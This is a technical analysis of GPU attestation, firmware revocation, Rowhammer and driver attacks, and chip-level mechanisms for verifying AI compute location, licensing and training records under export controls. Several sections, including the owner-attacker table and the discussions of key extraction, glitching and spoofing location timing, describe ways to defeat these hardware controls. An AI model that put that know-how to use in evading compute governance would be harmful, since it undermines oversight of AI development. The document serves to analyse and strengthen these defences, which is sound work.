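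On an A100, the checksum took 0.494 seconds. The team set the limit at 0.4964 seconds, and adding a single do-nothing instruction to the loop raised the fastest time to 0.4966 seconds, 0.0002 seconds over the limit. The verifier has to be in the same machine because internet delays vary by much more than that.

The host's CPU takes 21.6 to 102 seconds to calculate the expected answer, depending on the model. The customer's program then runs at normal speed.

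These figures come from a version without one of the planned defences, which is meant to stop an attacker from keeping a clean copy of the checking program and directing the checksum to it while running altered code. In that defence, the program rewrites some of its own instructions as it runs. However, the self-modifying version reached only 75% of the GPU's peak speed, leaving spare capacity in which an attacker could hide extra work. Filling that capacity raised the GPU's time to 12.4 seconds and the CPU's to at least 497 seconds, which the team considered impractical.

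SAGE also trusts the GPU driver, which the attacks by Quarkslab and IBM took over. It checks the GPU's cores but not its firmware processors, so an attacker in the GSP could probably wait for the check to finish and then change the page tables.

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) validates a GPU program by analysing its code before it runs, with only about 2% overhead on two language models, BERT and NanoGPT. Unlike a hash, this analysis can examine what a program is able to do, but it happens at load time, so it wouldn't detect a bit flip an hour later.

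### Error counts and other readings

Error-correcting memory (ECC) gives the clearest warning of Rowhammer. GPUThor caused 94 uncorrectable errors for its one silent error, and probably tens of thousands of single-bit flips that ECC corrected and should have counted. A healthy card would hardly produce errors at that rate, so an operator who watches the error counters has days to react before a takeover. Keeping ECC on can slow the card by up to 10%. The counters would not reveal an attack through the driver, the firmware or leftover data.

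The driver's other readings take almost no effort to collect, but they are useful only until the attacker controls the kernel, so an operator should copy them to another machine as they arrive.

### Repeating part of the work

A verifier can also repeat a sample of the calculation on hardware they trust and compare the answers. If a fraction *p* of the steps is wrong and the verifier repeats *n* steps chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong step is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% of the steps are wrong, repeating 300 gives a 95% chance. For a training run of 100,000 steps, this takes 0.3% of the original computing work, plus storage for the starting state of each sampled step.

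Comparing answers from two machines would have exposed GPUBreach's altered library at once, because the attack changed only the copy in one GPU's memory and the other machine would have a clean one. The comparison can't detect data theft, which leaves the answers unchanged.

Exact comparison is difficult because GPU threads finish in a varying order, which can change how a long sum rounds. A different model of GPU may also round differently. Ivanov and colleagues built a random number generator for the A100 from threads racing to write to the same location. The verifier has to accept small differences, and an attacker could hide small changes among them.

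### What an owner can suppress

All these methods are of some use to a cloud customer because the attacker usually starts with little control. An attacker who owns the machine starts with control of the operating system, the driver and the power switch. The table shows how this affects each method, and most of its entries are inferred from what the method trusts.

| Method | What an owner-attacker can do |
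|---|---|
| New attestation report | Delay or withhold it, or keep one compliant GPU to answer while others do forbidden work |
| Reset before the report | Skip it and send a normal report |
| WarpGuard | Send the verifier an invented log |
| SAGE | Use the trusted driver to interfere, or calculate the checksum on a faster GPU |
| Honeycomb | Change the program in GPU memory after the analysis |
| ECC counters | Turn ECC off where the card allows it, or modify the driver to show no errors |
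| Other driver readings | Falsify all of them |
| Repeated computation | Leave out work that they never declared |

SAGE accounts for the possibility of a faster GPU by assuming that the check runs on the fastest one in the machine. An inspector can't rely on that assumption when the owner buys the hardware and may have a newer model connected nearby.

Repeating the work is the most robust check, because the inspector compares the results on their own hardware. The owner has to hand over saved states before learning which steps the inspector will repeat. Otherwise, the owner could prepare only those steps. But repeating the work can't reveal a secret second workload. To find one, the inspector would need a measurement that doesn't pass through the owner's software. Wang and Oswald note that GPUs tend to give off more observable physical signals than CPUs because they use more power. A meter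 that the inspector installs on the power supply could show that a supposedly idle GPU was busy, though probably not what it was computing.

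## Patching, version rules and revocation for known flaws

A new attestation report can't show that somebody has broken into a GPU, but it includes the firmware version the GPU loaded. When a flaw in that version becomes public, the verifier can stop relying on chips that still run it. Ideally, the vendor releases a corrected version, and then the vendor or the verifier stops accepting the old version's reference manifest. Chips on the old version then fail attestation until their operators update them.

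A chip that no one has attacked can fail this check because it has a flaw that attackers now know how to exploit. An updated chip passes, even if an attacker used the flaw before the update to steal a key or a model.

### How NVIDIA withdraws a version

NVIDIA signs each manifest with a certificate, and the verifier's software checks with an NVIDIA service that the certificate is still valid. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the service's change log, the service began in July 2023, covering H100 chips and the manifests for their drivers and VBIOS. In August 2024 NVIDIA added coverage of the switches that connect GPUs to one another.

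If NVIDIA revokes a manifest's certificate, every chip on that version starts to fail, wherever it is. According to NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy*, the default rule accepts a device only if the service answers "good" and the answer contains the random number from the request. The troubleshooting guides from NVIDIA tell users what to do about each kind of failure:

| Problem | What the user should do |
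|---|---|
| NVIDIA has revoked the certificate of a driver or VBIOS manifest | Switch to a version that NVIDIA has not revoked |
| The manifest's certificate has expired | Update to a newer version |
| NVIDIA has revoked the GPU's own certificate | Stop using the device and replace it |
| The GPU's own certificate has expired | Replace the device |

Certificate expiry will rarely take a GPU out of use. In the sample results in NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation*, the certificates for the driver and VBIOS manifests expire in February and April 2027, but the GPU's certificate expires on December 31, 9999.

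NVIDIA's guides contain no rule for when the company will revoke a manifest and no commitment to revoke one after each security bulletin. The only revocation reason they explain is "certificate hold", which marks early-access software rather than software with a known flaw. A verifier can choose to accept software on hold, in which case NVIDIA adds a warning to the result. By default, a driver with a published flaw still passes verification as long as its manifest's certificate is good.

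A verifier also has to check with a separate status service whether each manifest is still valid, because NVIDIA's list of downloadable manifests shows only their names. The IETF wiki's sample listing, for example, includes driver 535.104.05, which is older than 535.309.01, the May 2026 fix for the same series.

Machines without an internet connection can't check revocation status online. For them, NVIDIA sells Trust Outpost, which NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes as an on-premises verifier that uses stored copies of manifests and status responses. After a revocation, a stored "good" response doesn't change until someone refreshes it. An inspector should keep the stored copies on their own machine, since an owner who controls them could stop refreshing them.

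### Setting a minimum version

Customers can reject a flawed driver or VBIOS version before NVIDIA revokes it. They can write their own acceptance rules in Rego, a language for access policies, and test any field in the verification results, including the driver and VBIOS versions. NVIDIA's sample rule checks only that each device is a GPU and that its measurements match, so it would accept any old version with a valid manifest.

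Another weakness of the sample is that its rule tests only whether the measurement comparison field has a value, which can be "success" or "fail". Rego treats any text as true, so the rule on its own would accept "fail". NVIDIA's software may reject such a device before it applies the rule, but a customer who copies the sample should test for "success" explicitly.

A minimum-version rule needs a separate minimum for each driver series because NVIDIA maintains several series at once. Version 580.95.05, for example, has a higher number than 535.309.01 but lacks the May 2026 fixes. The software also has to compare each part of the version as a number. A text comparison would put 580.95.05 after the corrected 580.159.03 because 9 comes after 1.

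A rule that sets a minimum version in the GPU's attestation report covers only the firmware that came with the driver. Checking for a fix to the kernel module on the CPU requires a second rule on the virtual machine's own attestation, and neither rule covers fixes to the Virtual GPU Manager or the container toolkit. A version number also doesn't show whether an administrator has turned on an optional fix, such as AMD's clearing mode.

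CPU makers have dealt with some of these problems. A policy for Intel's SGX, which protects parts of an application, can set a minimum security version. The software's developer raises this single number when a release fixes something important, so a verifier doesn't have to interpret product versions. The server maker MiTAC Computing reports that, for a microcode flaw in AMD's server CPUs, a protected virtual machine can confirm from the CPU's attestation report that the fix is on. NVIDIA's list of results has neither a security version number nor a field for individual fixes.

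### Keeping old firmware off the chip

A verifier that rejects old firmware protects only the people who ask for a report. An owner could still load the old firmware between reports. To prevent that, the chip has to reject outdated code even when NVIDIA's signature is valid.

NVIDIA's *Ratcheting* explains how the company does this on its chips for cars:

1. Each piece of signed firmware contains a version number.
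2. The chip stores a minimum version in fuses, which software can raise but never lower.
3. At start-up, the chip compares the two numbers and stops if the firmware's is lower.
4. After an update, the start-up software raises the minimum, but only once both of the chip's copies of the firmware are new enough. Otherwise a fault in one copy could leave the chip with nothing it is willing to run.

The carmaker has to opt in before its vehicles raise the minimum version they accept. In secured chips, the start-up software then locks the fuses so that an attacker can't permanently disable the chip by raising the minimum too far.

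Old Falcon firmware checks its own version, and NVIDIA lists a check by the software that loads it as still "to be determined". Self-checking is weaker because it does nothing if the flaw is exploited before the check runs. The supply of fuses is also limited. The field for one Falcon security unit has 16 bits, and each increase in the minimum version uses one, so raising the minimum every month would use them up in 16 months.

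There is less public evidence for the H100. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading its Hopper server boards from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier, but it doesn't specify whether the chip would block an attempt. NVIDIA's *Forcing a Firmware Downgrade*, part of the guide to its DGX H100 servers, gives administrators a procedure for installing older firmware.

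The GSP's firmware ships with each driver. NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide suggests trying a different driver version after some failures, which implies that the chip accepts more than one firmware version. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published the oldest version an H100 will accept.

If old firmware had a flaw that exposed the secret in the chip's fuses, an owner could disconnect the machine, load that firmware once, read the secret and return to the current version. A version rule would then no longer help.

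AMD seems to have become stricter about firmware downgrades. According to Manuals.plus' *AMD MI200 Instinct Accelerator Instruction Manual*, a copy of AMD's guide, the update tool for the MI200 generation can return a card to earlier firmware. For the newer MI350X, AMD (2025) lists a corrected fault in which the server raised no alert when it blocked a downgrade, so at least some downgrades are blocked. AMD (2025) also advertises secure boot and attestation for the MI350 series in a brochure. Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation* describes an AMD video-processing card whose manifests have version numbers that only increase, so a verifier can recognise an outdated manifest.

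### How long chips stay exposed

Researchers usually report a flaw privately and agree on an embargo, a date before which they won't publish. The vendor uses the time to prepare a fix, while everyone else runs the flawed version without knowing it.

| Flaw | Reported | Public | Interval | State at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | 17 May 2025 | 15 July 2025 | 59 days | Fixed version available |
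| GPUThor | 29 April 2026 | 25 August 2026 | 118 days | Advice to turn on ECC and the IOMMU; the memory stays vulnerable |
| LeftoverLocals | September 2023 | 16 January 2024 | About 4 months | Some products still unfixed |
| GPUBreach | 11 November 2025 | Early April 2026 | About 146 days | NVIDIA had told the researchers only that it might update its Rowhammer notice |

NVIDIA shipped fixes for Quarkslab's driver bugs just under four months after the report, which is within the same range. The container flaw was fixed fastest, probably because it came from one unsafe setting in a small program.

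Lin and colleagues told Google, Microsoft and Amazon about GPUThor before publishing it, as they had with GPUBreach. Those companies could change their settings early, while smaller companies renting out the same cards had to wait until publication.

Delays in releasing and installing a fix add up. Suppose that 10,000 chips have a flaw that a researcher reports on day 0. The vendor releases a fix on day 118, the length of the GPUThor embargo, and every 14 days operators update half of the chips that still need it. There are 5,000 unpatched chips on day 132, 2,500 on day 146 and 1,250 on day 160. The number doesn't fall below 100 until day 216.

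Until the fix is released on day 118, all 10,000 chips pass any version check because no fixed version exists. The fleet accumulates 1,180,000 unpatched chip-days (one unpatched chip for one day) before the fix and at most 280,000 afterwards. Version rules and revocation can affect only the chip-days after the fix, which are at most about 19% of the total.

The earlier chip-days are less dangerous on average because few people know of the flaw during the embargo. But some attackers may have found it independently, and the count leaves out the time before a researcher reported the flaw, when it may have been in the code for years.

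### When finding flaws becomes easier

Once a fix is out, attackers can compare it with the old version, as the security company LevelBlue did with two NVIDIA driver builds released days apart in April 2026. The unpatched chips in the example are therefore in more danger on day 132 than they were on day 117.

AI tools speed up both attackers and defenders. They can search driver code for new flaws, compare versions to locate a fix, and help programmers write corrections. Outsiders can't easily judge whether GPU software flaws are now found faster than they are fixed. The length of NVIDIA's September 2026 bulletin at least shows that the company can fix many flaws at once. But a bulletin normally lists a flaw only when a fix is ready, so the totals leave out reported flaws still waiting for one. They also don't separate flaws found by AI tools from those found by people.

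GPUBreach suggests that some fixes are slow to arrive. Five months after reporting the driver's missing checks, Lin and colleagues described no fix from NVIDIA. AI tools might have written the checks within days, but NVIDIA would still have had to test them on many kinds of hardware, sign the new driver and persuade customers to install it.

AI speeds up installing patches less than any other step. If the vendor in the example had released the fix in 30 days instead of 118, total exposure would have fallen by 60%, from 1,460,000 chip-days to 580,000, but nearly half of the remainder would have come from slow updating.

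More frequent fixes would also leave operators behind more of the time. If an important fix came out every 16 weeks, roughly the spacing of NVIDIA's January, May and September bulletins, and operators updated at the rate in the example, on average about a quarter of the chips would lack the newest fix. With a fix every four weeks, the average would be three quarters. A verifier that required the newest version would then refuse most chips on most days, so it would have to choose which fixes matter enough to require.

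### Flaws that no update removes

New drivers and firmware will not strengthen the memory cells on an RTX A6000. Operators can turn on ECC and the IOMMU, but NVIDIA's list of attestation results has no field for either, so a remote verifier would have to learn the settings some other way. After an uncorrectable error, the card also retires the affected memory row and uses a spare one from the next reset. This repairs worn-out memory but is a poor defence against Rowhammer, because a silent error never triggers it. A replacement A6000 will probably have equally weak memory, because the weakness isn't limited to a few faulty cards.

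Faults in read-only boot code are just as permanent. The Falcon flaw in NVIDIA's chips from Maxwell to Turing is an example, though those chips don't produce an attestation report like the H100's that a verifier could refuse. If somebody found a similar fault in the H100's read-only code, NVIDIA would face a choice it has not yet had to make in public. It could revoke the certificates of every affected chip, and owners following its own guide would then buy replacements. Or it could leave the certificates valid and let each verifier decide whether to accept the chips, which seems much more likely given what they cost.

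A similar problem develops more slowly as chips age. DGX H100 servers still get updates, but the July 2026 release described in NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* contains no fixes for the GPUs. Once NVIDIA stops making drivers for a generation, its last driver remains the newest, and a rule that requires the newest driver will accept it indefinitely while the list of known flaws grows. The manifest's certificate gives some protection, because the chip fails verification when the certificate expires. With no newer version to install, the verifier then has to retire the chip or ignore the expiry date.

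The computer industry has tended to keep old hardware working. On a Microsoft community page about expiring secure-boot certificates in PCs, a commenter who doesn't speak for the company writes that nobody plans to revoke the old certificate for graphics cards and similar devices. Old cards would then keep starting normally, but PCs would also keep accepting any flawed code signed with that certificate.

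### Strict rules and lax ones

Operators object that strict version rules stop machines that are working properly. The update is fairly quick. NVIDIA estimates 69 to 85 minutes for the main part of a DGX H100 server and 11 minutes for the part that contains the GPUs. Updating 10,000 GPUs in servers of eight would therefore take about 16,000 GPU-hours at most, or 0.5% of the fleet's capacity over two weeks.

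The other burdens of patching are larger and harder to predict. AMD (2025) warns that a firmware bundle for its MI325X accelerator also requires a ROCm software upgrade, and a company then has to test its own programs again. Operators may also depend on a supplier for updates. In the forum thread *Firmware update on H100 GPU*, owners whose VBIOS was too old for confidential mode could get a newer one only through the company that sold them the hardware. A later NVIDIA release again raised the H100's minimum firmware version, to 1.8.0, and set different minimums for the H800 and H20.

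Strict rules can also cause false alarms, such as those NVIDIA traced to Hopper memory repairs. A mistaken revocation would cause far more, because every verifier that follows the defaults would refuse the same version within minutes. Even Intel's local verifier depends on NVIDIA for manifests and certificate status.

A lax rule has a cost as well, and the example gives a rough idea of it:

| When the verifier starts to refuse the old version | Chips refused that day | Chip-days accepted after the fix came out |
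|---|---|---|
| Day 118, with the fix | 10,000 | 0 |
| Day 132 | 5,000 | 140,000 |
| Day 146 | 2,500 | 210,000 |
| Day 160 | 1,250 | 245,000 |
| Never | 0 | 280,000 |

Refusing the old version at once would shut down the whole fleet. Refusing it after two weeks prevents half of the remaining exposure, but refusing it after six weeks prevents only an eighth, so a long grace period loses most of the benefit. Real operators update less evenly than the example assumes. Some would update sooner if they knew the deadline, and some never update unless a machine stops working, so even a late rule is better than none.

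The right deadline also depends on who might exploit the flaw. If only a co-tenant can exploit a bug, a bank that rents whole GPUs and runs only its own software can wait for a convenient weekend to fix it, but a cloud company that runs strangers' containers has much less time.

An inspector has the least reason to be patient with late updates. Most operators who miss a deadline are busy or careful, but an owner who wants to defeat a control gains from every day on the old version, especially after someone publishes a working exploit. The inspector can't tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary one, so they could let the chip continue low-risk work during the grace period and refuse to count anything else it does until it has updated. The deadline should run from the day the fix came out, since an owner could claim to have heard about it late.

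## From a valid boot report to trust in what the chip does later

Version rules keep a verifier from accepting firmware with known flaws. Proposals to govern AI through its chips need more, because they assume that a chip that boots correctly will keep enforcing a rule, or reporting accurately, for months or years. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND, both American research organisations, published early versions of the idea in 2024, CNAS in *Secure, Governable Chips* and RAND in its work on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are controls built into a chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites both for the proposal that a chip could prove its location remotely.

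Getting from a valid boot report to lasting trust takes five premises:

1. The report comes from a genuine chip.
2. The firmware that the chip measured is the firmware that started.
3. That firmware has no flaw that the attacker can use.
4. It stays uncompromised for as long as the rule applies.
5. Nothing that the chip didn't measure can alter the property that matters, such as the chip's location or the amount of work it has done.

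If all five are true, the chip will keep enforcing or reporting that property. The boot report supports only the first two premises.

### A genuine chip

The fused secret and NVIDIA's certificates are good evidence for this premise, and they could have helped in a recent smuggling case. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly sent servers to China illegally and showed inspectors non-working replicas, which had the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers but could not have signed an attestation. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors first check serial numbers and then ask a powered-on chip for an attestation.

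A copied key would defeat this check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls key extraction the main security issue for chips that report their location, and adds that it is unclear how well an H100 protects its key. There is no public case of key extraction from an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. An inspector might notice a copied key if the same identity responded from two places, but a careful owner would let only the copy respond.

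### Approved firmware at the start

Secure boot and the measurements make it hard to start altered firmware through software alone, but someone with physical access to the chip can attack the hardware. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that disturbing a chip's voltage during the signature check can make an unprotected chip accept unsigned firmware.

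Designers can make the chip repeat the check, and NVIDIA has described such protections in its newer processors. On an H100, altered firmware should also produce a different signing key, unless the attacker disturbs the measurement too. This premise is therefore fairly strong for a customer but weaker for an inspector whose opponent can ruin several chips while practising.

### No flaw that the attacker can use

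Only a mathematical proof could establish that firmware has no exploitable flaw. Petrie and Aarne write that the security logic on NVIDIA's small processors "appears to be formally verified", but NVIDIA's public proof covers only the separation kernel. The company was still fixing firmware flaws in September 2026.

The premise can still be true for some attackers. An outsider who can't run code on the machine can use few of these flaws, but an attacker who owns the machine can use nearly all the serious ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the hardware security problems of on-chip verification "severe" and "unsolved", and notes that manufacturers can fix some firmware flaws after a chip is made but usually can't fix hardware flaws.

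### No compromise after the start

An inspector needs to know whether anyone has compromised the chip. They can't observe a compromise directly, so they end up arguing about flaws instead. But flawed firmware works correctly until somebody attacks it, and an attacker can make a chip fail by flipping bits in its memory even if its firmware is perfect.

NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, runs attestation daily or on demand. NVIDIA writes that these checks ensure every GPU has a "known-good configuration that is untampered with and up to date". Like any repeated attestation, the checks are good evidence of what the chip loaded, but not of whether somebody has since taken it over.

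Shortening the time this premise has to cover is a better way to defend it. A customer who needs a GPU for two hours has to assume much less than a regulator who needs a limit to hold for three years.

### Nothing unmeasured that matters

The GPU doesn't measure the kernel-mode driver on the CPU, the GPU programs, the page tables or the host's settings. Whether that matters depends on the property being checked. For example, a rule that expires on a certain date needs an accurate clock. If the firmware gets the time from the host, the owner can extend the rule or end it early by changing the host's clock, and every measurement will still be correct.

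One answer is to measure more, for instance by having the virtual machine hash its driver as it loads. That works against a customer's outside attackers, but the owner still controls everything measured later. The other answer is to choose a property that the unmeasured parts can't change.

### Four uses

| Use | Attacker | What is hardest to establish | Is it still useful to discover a failure later? |
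|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a cloud customer's data | Host operator, or a hostile program inside the customer's virtual machine | No compromise while the data is on the chip | Hardly, because the data is gone |
| Verifying location | Owner | That the signing key has stayed inside the chip | Yes |
| Metering or licensing | Owner | No usable flaw, for the whole period | Partly, because the owner has already done the extra work |
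| Proving what was computed | Owner | That nothing unmeasured changed the work or the record | Yes, if the inspector has kept evidence |

All four need a genuine chip and approved firmware.

### A customer's data

NVIDIA designed confidential mode for this use, and the five premises are most plausible here. The customer controls the virtual machine, can require recent versions, and needs protection only while the job runs. The operator has contracts and a reputation to lose. Petrie and Aarne think this type of protection may be good enough within one country, where a major effort to defeat it would be hard to hide.

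The weak spot is the customer's own virtual machine. Gu and colleagues observe that most published attacks on GPU hardware assume the attacker shares an execution domain with the victim, so these attacks become critical once an attacker breaks into that machine. A customer should therefore keep untrusted code out of the virtual machine, or treat the attestation as protecting only against the host.

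### Where a chip is

*5G CATS* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's attestation contains no information about a GPU's location. Location schemes add a timing test, in which a landmark (a server at a known place) sends the chip a random challenge and times the signed answer. The chip's greatest possible distance from the landmark is *r* = ½*ρκc*, where *ρ* is the round-trip time, *c* is the speed of light and *κ* is the fraction of *c* at which the signal travels. In optical fibre, this is about 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time, so a chip that answers in 5 milliseconds is within 500 km. Time spent signing increases the calculated distance unless the inspector subtracts it.

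*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a method that identifies rented GPUs by a physical fingerprint instead of a built-in key. The method also uses response times to estimate where a chip is. According to the paper, a quick answer proves that the chip is near the landmark, because a hostile host can't make a signal travel faster. The host can add delay, however, so a slow answer proves nothing about location. The method located a B200 (a Blackwell chip) to within 79 km in a region with many landmarks, and an older V100 to within 298 km.

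Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners could use private fibre to shorten response times and make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This can work if the inspector converts time into distance using typical internet speeds. Suppose internet traffic in a region usually covers only 50 km per millisecond because its routes are indirect. An inspector using that figure would read 10 milliseconds as 500 km, when a chip on a direct private line could be 1,000 km away. Using the physical limit on signal speed instead prevents this error, but it enlarges the area where the chip could be, which may then include a forbidden country.

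Location checks therefore depend less on uncompromised firmware than the other uses do. An attacker who takes over the driver can delay or withhold an answer, but can't make a distant chip seem closer. A firmware flaw matters mainly if it exposes the key, because then a cheap computer beside the landmark can answer while the GPU runs abroad. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists as open research questions how to keep keys from chip owners and how the scheme could work in data centres without an internet connection.

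The inspector also has to treat a missing reply as a failure. A correct location doesn't identify the chip's user, so a timing check can't detect a breach of the US rule of November 2026 that restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chip clusters abroad.

### NVIDIA's location software

The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that NVIDIA's software infers a GPU's location from delays in communication with the company's servers and uses the GPU's confidential-computing features. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it will require Fleet Intelligence at neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers to check that chips are where they should be. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new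 strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA has not disclosed penalties for customers who do not comply.

The tool's agent, the program that collects the data, runs on the host. This suits a tool that helps a company look after its own GPUs, but it leaves the agent under the control of an owner who may want to cheat. The GPU's signature protects the result, but NVIDIA supports attestation in Fleet Intelligence only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. The service monitors Hopper chips such as the H100 without attestation, so an inspector would be relying on readings that the owner can falsify.

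### What US law would require

The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders had cleared it for the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

A June 2026 version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), accepts mechanisms including on-site audits, location checks with landmark servers, and periodic "attestations". In the bill, an attestation is a company's confirmation that all its chips are accounted for, not a report signed by a device. The Commerce Department could not use the act to require a kill switch, or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware. The first technical checks would therefore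 rely on the key storage and firmware that chips already have.

The deadlines are in an odd order. The department would have to require a mechanism within a year of enactment, but its detailed study of the mechanisms would be due only after two years. That study would cover how easily owners could tamper with the mechanisms, what tampering at scale would cost, and whether the mechanisms introduce new vulnerabilities. An early rule could still catch careless smugglers, but the government would set it before estimating what tampering would cost a capable one.

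The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, argued in March 2026 that even the basic requirement may be too hard, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA's decision to make its tool mandatory for some customers has largely settled whether tracking can work at all, but how well it resists a determined owner is still an open question.

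### Metering and licensing

With a licence, the chip would enforce limits on its own use as well as report its state. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that would need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep running. The regulator would sign a licence for one chip and a fixed period or amount of work, and the firmware would check the signature, count down and stop the chip when the licence ran out.

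This use requires every premise to hold for the whole period, even when the chip's owner is the attacker. The owner can defeat it by skipping the check, resetting the counter, feeding the firmware a false time or reusing an old licence. The risk of detection won't necessarily deter the owner. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who stop if they are likely to be found out, from overt ones, who will break a commitment openly. Evidence of tampering is enough against covert adversaries, but the chip itself would have to stop working to counter a state that has decided to abandon an agreement.

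One advantage of licences over a fixed limit is that they expire. A regulator can refuse to renew one until the chip runs corrected firmware, and an owner with a temporary exploit has to keep it working through every renewal.

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls embedding backdoors and kill switches in chips "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The danger is real, since a thief who stole the licensing key might unlock every chip, or shut down hospitals and banks by withholding valid licences. But the chips already depend on NVIDIA keeping its firmware signing key secret, because anyone who stole it could write firmware that customers' GPUs accept. A remote switch would make a stolen key more valuable, and perhaps usable without first breaking into each machine.

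The objection is much weaker against location checks, which don't need the ability to disable the chip. *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to NVIDIA from the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, makes this point about the bill, which rules out requiring kill switches. But a location check adds code that handles network messages, and that code can have flaws.

### Proving what was computed

Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, two companies that Petrie and Aarne discuss, are trying to produce a trustworthy record of how a developer trained a model. Keys in the CPU and GPU sign both a record of the software loaded at the start and a temporary key, which then signs the code and data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check the signatures.

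The record shows what the protected virtual machine submitted, which may differ from what the GPU executed. An owner who exploits the driver after startup could have a program signed and then alter it in GPU memory, much as GPUBreach altered a mathematics library. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that software of this kind also can't prevent the owner from running undeclared work on other machines.

The log is still useful because it commits the owner to a detailed account before the inspector chooses which steps to repeat on trusted hardware. Repeating steps this way requires much weaker assumptions about the owner's GPU than relying on a signed log alone, but the owner must share the model and data or trust the place where the inspector repeats the steps.

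### What boot attestation is worth

Avellar and Grunewald argue that a mechanism can be useful even if it can be evaded, as long as evasion is difficult enough. Boot attestation meets that standard. It exposes dummy servers, swapped chips and forged firmware, and combined with version rules, it forces owners to install fixes. An owner who can't load altered firmware directly needs an exploit, and must reapply it after restarts and keep everyone involved quiet.

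Those costs will stop most smugglers and careless operators, but they are small for a government that wants tens of thousands of chips. The same mechanism can therefore be adequate for enforcing export controls against resellers but not for a treaty between rival states.

### One chip or every chip

The consequences of a successful attack depend heavily on whether its product works on other chips.

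| What the attacker has | Chips affected | Can the manufacturer repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| A signing secret shared by all chips, as on the Tegra X1 | The whole model | Not on chips already made |
| A flaw in read-only boot code | The whole model, one attack per chip | No |
| A flaw in firmware or a driver | Every chip on that version | Yes, unless the flaw exposed fused secrets |
| One chip's fused secret, taken physically | One chip | No, but NVIDIA can revoke its certificate |
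| Weak memory cells found by hammering | One card, though the method carries over to similar cards | No |

Suppose an attack costs *F* + *cN* in total, where *F* is the cost of developing it, *c* the cost of applying it to one chip and *N* the number of chips. As an invented example, a firmware exploit costs $5 million to develop and $10 per chip to apply, and a physical attack costs $1 million to develop and $5,000 per chip to apply. For 100 chips, the physical attack costs $1.5 million and the firmware exploit about $5 million. For 10,000 chips, the physical attack costs $51 million and the firmware exploit $5.1 million. The two attacks cost the same at about 800 chips.

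An owner with a large data centre would therefore look for a software flaw first, and a published exploit would cut the development cost for the next owner almost to zero. AI tools that find flaws also reduce *F* much more than *c*. A good control should leave the attacker only slow work on individual chips. The cost estimate in Huizenga's amendment would be most informative if it separated *F* from *c*.

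Unique keys don't guarantee that an attacker must break each chip separately. Petrie and Aarne discuss an enclosure whose electrical properties generate a secret, so that opening it destroys the key needed to decrypt the chip's firmware. They point out that an attacker who obtained the decrypted firmware once could unlock all their devices, and that a single rogue employee could leak it.

### A small processor outside the driver's control

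The most developed design for this is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a guarantee processor, which checks rules about how a chip is used, and enclosing both the chip and the processor in a tamper-proof casing. Either the owner alone or a quorum of states could set the rules. According to the proposal, early versions may have to compromise on security.

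In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which might sit on a modified network card. Even a thorough compromise of the GPU's firmware and driver would not then give the owner control over the data the processor receives on that path. The five premises are still needed, but they now apply to a small program that outsiders can read and examine far more easily than the GSP's closed firmware.

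The processor could also repeat part of the GPU's work. A Blackwell chip has 192 streaming multiprocessors, its main calculating units, so rechecking one unit at a time would take roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power. If a program cheated on a single unit and the processor chose units at random, 574 checks would give a 95% chance of catching it. This assumes the processor gets the true inputs and outputs. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify data on its way to a plug-in device. NVIDIA's confidential mode also currently blocks other companies' devices from reading GPU memory directly.

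Another of their options is to enforce the rules on a processor already inside the GPU, such as the GSP, which has full access to the chip and would be hard to tamper with physically. This could be ready much sooner than new hardware. But the GSP also accepts commands from the owner's driver, so it is a risky place to enforce a rule that the owner wants to break.

The main drawback of separate hardware is how long it takes to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with a built-in guarantee processor would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that an add-on location device would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. The June text of the Chip Security Act would not let the government use the Act to require either kind of hardware.

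*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of independent security blocks across each chip to remove the single point of failure. An attacker with a probe would have to defeat many of them. But if the blocks share one design, a logic flaw in it could let an attacker defeat all of them at once.

### Inspections and random samples

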